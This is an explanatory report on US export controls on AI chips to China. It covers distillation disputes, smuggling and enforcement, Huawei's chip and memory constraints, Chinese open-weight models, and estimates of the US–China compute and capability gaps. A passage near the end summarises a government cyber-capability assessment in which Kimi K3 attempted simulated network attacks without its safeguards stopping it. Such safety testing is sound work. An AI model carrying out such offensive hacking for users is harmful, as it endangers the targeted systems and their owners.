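If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1. That is far too little to train a model from scratch, but the number of exchanges is 20 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's R1 experiment. The figure for DeepSeek, the best-known of the three, is by far the smallest and would support only a modest effort.

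Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and information from other firms. It did not publish the logs, so outsiders cannot check who controlled the accounts. A large number of exchanges also does not prove that a company trained on them, because developers use rival models to write code and compare results. Anthropic argued that the volume and repetitive pattern of the requests did not look like ordinary use.

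The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters. DeepSeek had addressed an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when it published R1 in the journal *Nature*. Its denial, which does not cover later models, said it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages used to train R1's underlying model contained some text generated by OpenAI's models.

Many critics found the complaint hypocritical because American developers had trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. This is a fair objection to the companies' moral position, but it matters less to the US government, which worries that distillation lets Chinese developers benefit from computing power they could not buy.

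In April the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and promised to share information with the affected companies. Chinese officials rejected the accusation. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about suspected distillation attempts.

Anthropic and OpenAI have policed distillation much more aggressively since September, according to Parekh. Chinese researchers say the companies' newest models give weaker answers to suspicious accounts and leave a statistical fingerprint in their text. Such a fingerprint is usually a set of slight preferences among equally suitable words. It can't be detected in a single sentence, but a model trained on enough of the text may pick up the same preferences, which could give a laboratory better evidence of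 copying than account records.

These defences may give honest customers worse answers if the system misclassifies them. They also cannot recover outputs that Chinese developers have already collected.

### Enforcement

BIS has few people to enforce its rules. In 2025, one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress raised the agency's budget by 23 percent for 2026, to about $235 million. That is roughly a twentieth of what Megaspeed is thought to have spent on Nvidia equipment.

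Staffing alone does not explain why BIS took so long to list Megaspeed. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and its agents visited the company and interviewed Alice Huang in June 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, but BIS took another 17 months to list it.

Press reports cited by Rhodium Group say the department paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. Bessent publicly blamed Lutnick for the delay. ChinaTechNews.com reports that Trump defended Lutnick, saying he had been careful not to upset China. If Trump's explanation is right, the trade truce weakened enforcement of chip controls even though no published agreement required it to. The Justice Department had meanwhile taken the lead in a criminal investigation, which can lead other agencies to hold back, but Megaspeed already knew it was under scrutiny.

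To enforce its export controls, Washington also depends on governments with other priorities. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said "we do not enforce America's export controls", according to IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026). Singapore helps with American checks and investigates breaches of its own law. But Wong said Megaspeed's chips had gone to other countries without entering Singapore, and that the United States had not supplied all the information his government requested.

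One proposal would automate some of the checking. A trusted server would send a chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal from a server in Singapore would take at least 38 milliseconds to reach a chip in Shanghai and return. A reply within 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy.

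Nvidia has developed optional location software of this kind. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make some form of security check compulsory for exported AI chips. Under the version that a House committee passed in March, the Commerce Department could choose between methods such as location checks and periodic inspections, and would have up to a year to impose them. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-expert, Rehman (2026) argues that inspections should instead be random, since a company that knows the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand.

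Location checks also don't show who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia can pass every check while training a model for a company in Beijing. Cloud providers can partly fill this gap by looking at patterns of power and network use. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. They also become less accurate when a job is split between providers.

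Supporters of stricter controls have been trying since July to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Beijing called the three bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed them on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

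The text published on 8 December contains versions of all three, as Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report:

- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require businesses to track their chips.
- The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. McGuire said its sponsors had softened it but that it would still block several important tools that China can buy today.

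McGuire also said the defence bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. This would give BIS's new rule a firmer legal basis.

None of these measures is law yet, but the House could vote within days. McGuire reads the bill as also banning Blackwell exports to China for 18 months. That would keep Trump from offering Xi those chips in a trade deal until about mid-2028.

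## How China has responded with its own chips and open models

Washington can try to cut off smuggled chips, rented data centres and distillation, but two other Chinese responses depend less on American supply. Huawei and its rivals make AI chips in China, and developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models.

### Making chips without the best machines

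Huawei designs the Ascend series, China's leading AI chips, and relies increasingly on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, to make them. SMIC cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it uses older machines that use light with a longer wavelength. SMIC prints a pattern in several passes to draw finer lines than that light allows in one exposure. This takes longer and leaves more room for error. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about twice as many.

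Errors matter more on large pieces of silicon, or dies. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of dies that work is roughly

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a process on which 70 percent of phone-chip dies measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect rate, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

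Huawei probably chose smaller dies for its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, because a larger share of them come out working. The 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip of 2025, has two of about 665. In Epoch AI's example, the yield would be about 35 percent for the smaller die and 18 percent for the larger one. The choice is still surprising, because Epoch AI's output figures imply that the older 910C does more calculation per chip than the 950, which has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 8,000, roughly half the H100's.

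Huawei was able to use larger dies in 2025 partly because TSMC had made many of them. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around US export controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* puts the resulting stockpile at more than 2.9 million dies, enough for about 1.45 million two-die chips.

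SMIC may now have enough capacity to replace them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC's advanced lines would handle 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and that Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 of those. Tao reports SMIC's own figure of 1.12 million wafers a month, but that figure counts eight-inch wafers and includes older, simpler chips. It equals about 500,000 of the twelve-inch wafers that advanced factories use, and the forecast advanced lines would make up about an eighth of that total.

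Production is still slow. SMIC and its partners need about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with three for a similar process at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Huawei also has to share SMIC's advanced production lines with competitors such as Cambricon, which aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

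### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) now limits China's production of AI chips more than SMIC does. It is made of memory dies stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the market. In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of HBM to China. Chinese companies had already stockpiled about 13 million stacks, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its share in 2026.

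China's best hope of replacing them is CXMT, its largest memory maker. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, relays a Reuters report from October that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E, a recent generation of the memory, is usable. For SK Hynix, the usable share is around 70 percent. In testing, CXMT's version performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

Stacking helps explain the size of that difference. If a maker adds each of 12 layers successfully 97 percent of the time, 69 percent of its stacks work (0.97¹²). At 90 percent per layer, only 28 percent do. CXMT may therefore be only a few percentage points behind on each layer, although real production has other sources of failure.

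In late November, no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026). CXMT expected to begin limited production by the end of the year. Huawei ships chips with what it calls its own HBM but has not said who makes it.

Huawei has designed its products around the HBM shortage. Reading a user's prompt depends mostly on computing power, while writing the answer depends mostly on memory speed, so Huawei sells one version of the 950 for each stage. The 950PR, for reading prompts, probably uses a slower and more plentiful kind of memory. The 950DT, for writing answers, uses HBM and moves data two and a half times as fast.

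The shortage has also raised prices. Huawei now quotes more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which cites Reuters as putting the increase at 20 to 50 percent in two months. Bloomberg put the increase at 60 percent in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), published in The Straits Times. At the $20,000 Epoch AI had assumed for the card, Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar. At $37,000, it offers more than six times as much, if the B300 still costs the $40,000 Epoch AI assumed.

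### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes. Epoch AI estimates, based on where Huawei could get the memory, that the company will make about 1.5 million in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025.

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
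| Ascend 950DT | HBM made in China | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Together these chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of the estimated range. By May 2026, BIS had approved close to 880,000 H200-class chips for China, and an H200 computes as fast as an H100. If all of them had arrived, they would have supplied about as much computing power as a year of Huawei's production.

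The third row of the table looks too high, because CXMT was still preparing for limited production of HBM3E in October and Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an Ascend chip. Without that row, the total would be about 1.26 million chips. The smuggling figures are even weaker. Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory, and calls them highly speculative.

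Other figures for Huawei's output count either dies or finished units. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports a plan for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including some already in stock. At two dies per chip, that would be up to 800,000 chips. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million finished units. None of these figures would bring Huawei close to Nvidia.

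Huawei now expects to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei also admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand. Launching a better chip early does little to ease that shortage if Huawei lacks the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to put in it. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei also obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it that year, its output would still reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

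### Joining weaker chips together

Chinese developers can partly make up for weak chips by linking more of them. Nvidia connects 72 chips in a rack so that each can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does the same with 384 chips across 16 racks, though each link is less than half as fast. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, joins up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. Nvidia's B300 calculates nearly seven times as fast as an Ascend 950 at 4-bit precision, so a full SuperPoD has as much raw computing power as about 17 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

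Estimates from 2025 suggest that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses nearly four times as much electricity as one of Nvidia's Blackwell racks but provides less than twice the computing power, so each calculation takes more than twice the energy. China can supply this electricity more easily than most countries because it generates over twice as much as the United States, but operators still have to pay for power and cooling. A larger system also has more cables, switches and optical parts that can fail.

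The second drawback is that the system is harder to program. Huawei cannot give all 8,192 chips in a SuperPoD full-speed connections to one another, so it groups them into racks of 64, then pods of 1,024, then the full system. Data going between distant chips has to share crowded links. Programmers must therefore divide up a job so that the chips that communicate most are close together, or chips will sit idle waiting for data. Huawei has not published measurements showing how well the system handles this traffic.

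Huawei's programming software, CANN, is also much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia, Epoch AI reports. Leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones more for running finished models, according to The Straits Times. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models. At 250,000 yuan each, they would cost about $6 billion.

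### Getting more from each chip

Chinese developers have also learned to train good models with less compute. The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, which DeepSeek trained on H800s, the version of the H100 with slower links between chips.

V3 has a "mixture of experts" design. Most of its 671 billion parameters are divided into many small networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. Only 37 billion parameters are active at a time (Grogan, 2026, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*). The computation needed for training depends on the active parameters, so at six operations per parameter per token, training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a tenth of what Llama 3.1 needed, although V3 has more parameters in total.

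DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which is faster and halves the memory each number takes up. It saved more memory by compressing the data a model stores about earlier text while generating more.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 further to reason through problems before answering. Grogan puts R1's cost at under $6 million, while Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites DeepSeek's paper in *Nature*, which reported $294,000 on 512 H800s. The larger figure is essentially the cost of training V3, and the smaller is the cost of turning V3 into R1. Neither includes failed experiments, salaries or buying the chips.

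These methods reduce computation more than memory use, because a system must keep all the experts loaded even if it uses only a few for each token. At 8 bits per parameter, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, which requires at least five 950DT chips. The design still suits Huawei's large systems, which can spread the experts over many chips so that each holds only a few.

Alibaba has taken the idea further with Qwen4-Max, released in November 2026, which has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 71 billion at a time, about 3 percent. PyTorchKR's summary of the Qwen4-Max launch (2026) reports that on Alibaba's own test of office work, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 with the previous model to $1.67.

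### Why publish the weights?

Although training a model is expensive, publishing its weights can help a Chinese developer that has too few chips to serve every user. Cloud companies in other countries can then run the model on hardware that the developer could not legally buy. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that Moonshot can still sell its own online service. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that Moonshot and Alibaba have also sought a share of the revenue from outside companies that host their models.

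Chinese developers also publish their models' weights because some customers distrust Chinese companies. A business that uses a Chinese company's online service sends the company data and depends on it to keep the service running. If the business has the weights, it can run the model on its own servers, and nobody in China can see the data or switch the model off. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes a manager at the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai) as saying that American customers otherwise "just don't accept your API", meaning its online service. Customers may still have grounds for suspicion when the weights are public, since it is hard to tell from them what the developer trained the model to do.

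Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers, which can tune their software to a published model without waiting for its developer. Volunteers and companies do the same, and Tao notes that an open-source project for running models on Ascend chips already supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that domestic products were rapidly breaking down CUDA's hold on developers, although it took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. If more models run well on Ascend, Huawei has more customers, and its engineers can learn from their complaints what to fix.

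The Chinese government has its own reasons to approve of open models. Ministries, banks and the armed forces can run a model offline if they have the weights, so no supplier can cut them off. Officials also offer open models to developing countries as a public good. And Washington has little power to stop the models from spreading; even the AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights.

Foreigners are using Chinese open models. The Takshashila Institution cites a study of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The study found that Chinese open models' share of use on OpenRouter rose from 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent a year later. OpenRouter's customers choose between models more freely than most people do, so their share of the whole market is probably much lower.

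### Did American restrictions cause it?

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a link between US policy and open AI development. They counted forks on GitHub, the website where many programmers share code. A fork is a developer's own copy of a project, usually made to change it or build on it.

The researchers examined the weeks around four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip factories, and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. After these events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project in the China-linked group (about one extra fork for every 7 projects) and by 0.012 in the US-linked group (about one for every 83). They also compared language-model projects with other software, to allow for changes that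 affected all programming.

The pattern fits the idea that restrictions make open models more attractive, but does not prove it. Jin and colleagues did not know where each developer was, so they used the time of day, counting forks up to hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub records events in universal time, so the "Chinese" period also includes Europe's working day and the American morning. That period is 18 hours long and the "American" one is six, so a worldwide rise spread evenly over the day would look three times as large in the China-linked group. The actual ratio is about twelve, so such a rise cannot explain the whole difference.

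The timing of the export controls also makes their effect hard to isolate. The researchers measured each rise from the week before the event, and in October 2022 that week fell in China's National Day holiday, when many programmers were off work. Forks would have risen afterwards even without new controls. The comparison with other software should correct for this, but the figures of 0.143 and 0.012 don't include that correction. Four days after the new controls in December 2024, Meta released Llama 3.3, which gave developers everywhere something new to copy.

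Jin and colleagues also found that US patents and patent applications almost never mention Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, though they often name Llama, ChatGPT and Claude. In scientific papers, however, American and Chinese researchers refer to Chinese open models at similar rates. They suggest that company lawyers prefer to leave Chinese models out of patents, and that patents therefore understate how much American businesses use them. Mentions may also be rare partly because US patent applications normally stay secret for 18 months.

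Other cases suggest that a chip shortage is neither necessary nor sufficient for a company to open its models. Meta had as many chips as it could afford when it published Llama's weights, and ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models closed even though it faces the same controls as Alibaba. Chinese government plans also encouraged open-source software years before the chip controls. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, calls it "an open question" whether China adopted openness by choice or out of necessity. The controls probably strengthened a strategy that already had other advantages, including the fame that R1 brought DeepSeek.

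### A lasting strategy or a phase?

Chinese companies have moved back and forth between open and closed models. Baidu once kept its models closed but later published some of its best, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes. Zhipu did the same after DeepSeek released R1. In spring 2026, Alibaba and Zhipu released several new models without publishing the weights, which ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributed to their need to make money. The Taipei Times (2026) similarly remarked that openness brings prestige but does not pay for training.

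Two releases in autumn 2026 show that Chinese labs differ on whether to publish model weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights 12 days later. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November without publishing the weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but Alibaba had also withheld the weights of Qwen 3 Max. According to PyTorchKR, Alibaba's August model, Qwen3.8-Max, was the first in the Max line with published weights, so it may turn out to be the exception. Alibaba still plans to publish smaller Qwen4 models.

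The companies' businesses explain much of the difference. Alibaba owns a large cloud service, so it has the hardware to run its models for customers and can sell them other things too. Moonshot has far less hardware and gains more from letting others run its models. A company like Alibaba can also publish its smaller models to attract developers and charge for its best one.

The government could end the practice sooner. Chinese legal scholars have proposed tiered rules under which companies could publish basic models freely, would need a security review to publish frontier models, and would generally have to keep the most sensitive ones closed. The proposal is not law, but Cheung and Wang report that the commerce ministry has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models. Webster thinks officials will step in only if they see risks they cannot reduce in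 other ways, such as removing dangerous material from training data. He adds that they may feel able to wait because American developers are ahead and will probably run into new dangers first.

China's domestic chips and open models currently support each other, because open models bring Huawei customers and foreign hosts make up for the chips that Chinese developers lack. That could change if Huawei solved its memory problem, since companies such as Moonshot could then serve more users themselves and would have less reason to let others host their models. Limited supplies of HBM make that unlikely for the next few years. The new limits on renting chips abroad give Moonshot more reason to publish its weights, but they also make it harder to train a model that foreigners will want to use.

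## What the controls have done to the gap between the two countries

The United States has several times as much AI computing power as China, but its best models are only months ahead. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group study (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), compares China with the G7 countries and their partners. It rates the G7 side dominant in chips, cloud computing and software applications, China dominant in raw materials and connected devices, and the two sides level in AI models.

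Export controls directly affect only China's access to compute. They may also affect how capable China's models are and how widely people adopt them, but many other things affect those too.

### The compute gap

Installed compute is the combined power of the AI chips that a country's companies have running. Nobody can count the chips directly, so analysts start from sales and estimate where the chips went. Rhodium Group forecasts that in 2027 the compute installed in the United States will be 7 or 12 times all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever it is, depending on US policy.

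Under this definition, a chip in Virginia that ByteDance rents counts toward both totals. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

Smuggling makes the Chinese total uncertain. Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips, far more than think tanks and the press have estimated were smuggled. Part of their evidence is a mismatch in customs records. Taiwan records exports by where it ships them, while China records imports by where they were made, and China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan does. Some of those servers are ordinary ones that anyone may sell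 to China, but those passing through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests that many contain AI chips. If China has twice as much compute as analysts think, an American lead estimated at seven times would be three and a half times.

National totals also don't show how the chips are divided among companies. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, cites an estimate that a leading American lab has compute equal to 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times what DeepSeek has. But American companies use much of their compute to answer customers' questions, which does not directly improve their next model.

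### Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group modelled two policies. Under the "transactional" policy, the Trump administration lets Chinese firms rent American AI chips but steers them to large US cloud companies. The American lead peaks at 7 times in 2027 and then shrinks. Under strict enforcement, the United States clamps down on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, which doubles the lead from 6 to 12 times in 2027. Both scenarios assume that Washington stops smuggling and unregulated renting, which it has not done so far.

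The result in 2030 depends heavily on how many chips China makes for itself.

| US compute as a multiple of China's in 2030 | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transactional policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement would have the largest effect if Chinese chipmakers fall short of expectations. In that case, assuming the same total American compute, Chinese firms would have less than a third of the compute they would have under the transactional policy. If Chinese chipmakers do well, the share would be three-fifths.

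Opponents of strict controls, including Jensen Huang, argue that tighter controls push China to make more chips. If they are completely right, strict enforcement leads to fast growth in Chinese chip production and the transactional policy leads to slow growth, and the American lead in compute in 2030 is 5 times in either case. On these figures, strict enforcement never leaves China with more compute in 2030 than the transactional policy would, and it gives the United States a bigger lead in the meantime.

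These ratios don't settle the argument. A China that is behind by five times but makes its own chips is in a stronger position than one that rents American chips, because Washington can't cut it off. The ratios also leave out Chinese retaliation and lost sales. Rhodium Group itself thinks an inconsistent mix of the two policies is most likely, because fear of retaliation and shifts in who has influence in the White House will keep the administration from committing to either.

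### The capability gap

Testers report the gap between models either as a difference in scores or as a delay, the time since the leading model first reached the trailing model's score. When they report delays, they are mostly comparing open-weight models with closed ones. This is a reasonable stand-in for comparing China with the United States, because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models and American companies make the strongest closed ones.

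The estimates below come from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) and Huxiu.

| Date | Gap | What it measures | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Hacking ability of open models | AISI |
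| September 2026 | About 4 months | Average delay of open models on Epoch AI's index | Mozilla |
| September 2026 | 4.4 months | Length of the tasks open models can complete | Mozilla |
| October 2026 | About 3 percent | Performance of the best Chinese models | China Daily |
| 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Delay of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka |
| 8 December 2026 | 18 points (47 against 65) | Best Chinese and American scores on Artificial Analysis's index | Huxiu |

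The 18-point gap is 28 percent of the American score, far larger than the 3 percent gap, and much of the difference comes from the tests. A percentage gap shrinks when a test becomes easy for all the models. If one model gets 97 percent of the questions right and another gets 94, their scores are about 3 percent apart, but the weaker model gets twice as many wrong.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites older figures from Stanford's AI Index, in which the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. The figures came from a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Voters there preferred the American model about two-thirds of the time when its lead was 9 percent, and about 54 percent of the time when its lead was 2 percent. The gap did narrow, but the website's ratings have an arbitrary starting point, so the percentages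 cannot be compared with those from other sources.

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, changed its index during the year. The gap was four points in January, and in September the best open model was three points behind on version 4 of the index. According to Huxiu, version 5 gives 60 percent of the weight to questions that are not public and 55 percent to complex tasks in which the model works as an agent. Chinese models do worse on such tasks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) explains that testers have to make such changes because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was designed, so a fixed set becomes misleading over time.

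The change of test does not explain all of the widening. In a little over a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18. At that pace, 18 points is about three months of American progress, close to Raschka's 93 days. When the leading models are improving quickly, a gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in what the models can do.

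Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month delay comes from data on task length. The research group METR measures how long tasks take a human expert and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For closed models, this length is 1.74 times that for open models and doubles every 5.5 months, so the delay is 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or about 4.4 months. The length for open models has been doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but the December scores suggest otherwise.

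### The Kimi K3 assessment

Governments have tested hacking ability more closely than anything else. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as American models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. AISI warned that these results did not predict whether open models would soon match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large jumps in April.

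Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, three months after those jumps. A week later AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found Kimi K3 well behind the leading closed American models.

ExploitBench measures how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, part of Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24 percent. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code. The best American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

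The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven.

UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance from those models. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in.

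The assessment supports the view that the United States had a substantial lead in a skill with obvious military uses. But that lead may not be enough, because an attacker with a poorly defended target does not need the best model. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and Moonshot was about to publish the weights.

### The adoption gap

Adoption is the hardest of these gaps to measure. Tao reports an official estimate that more than 700 million people in China, about half the population, had used generative AI by the end of June 2026. But such surveys count someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses one all day.

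Token counts capture heavy use better. Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for its customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That is twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled in late March. The comparison leaves out ChatGPT, though, and token counts give trivial and important uses the same weight. Companies that run downloaded models on their own machines usually don't appear in any count.

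An American lead in chips does not guarantee a lead in adoption. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a way to spread. The controls restrict what Chinese companies can buy and rent, but they do not stop a bank in Brazil from using the Chinese model Kimi on an American cloud service.

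Many customers do not need the best model. Cloutier and colleagues think Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's annual revenue rate above $65 billion. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing in areas other than the frontier, partly because of their constraints and partly because of government policy.

Low prices have been one of the main attractions of Chinese models, but that advantage is becoming less reliable. In July, AISI calculated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for the same number of tokens. But a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to use if it needs a lot of them. Huxiu reports that by December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at $1.01 per task, while Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored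 42 at $5.08.

### Do the controls starve Chinese developers of compute?

Supporters of the controls expect Chinese models to fall further behind as American developers use more and better chips. CNAS (2025), the Washington think tank whose smuggling estimates appear above, wrote in July 2025 that the capability gap should widen if technical trends held and the controls increasingly hindered China.

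The gap narrowed for most of the following year. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the overall gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. Chinese labs were still renting chips abroad, buying smuggled ones and using up stockpiles, so supporters can rightly answer that the year tested leaky controls. But if leaks can excuse every disappointing result, no result could show that the prediction was wrong.

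Chinese models are also closer behind than the compute gap alone would suggest. The computing power that large models need doubles every 6 to 10 months, according to research cited by Del Sozzo and colleagues. A country with one-seventh of the compute is 2.8 doublings behind, which would mean a delay of 17 to 28 months if nothing else mattered. On most measures, Chinese models are three to seven months behind. Published research, distillation and more efficient training presumably account for much of the difference.

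That makes the events of autumn 2026 hard to interpret, because Chinese labs came under pressure on chips and distillation at the same time, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes. The clearest report of delays, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies.

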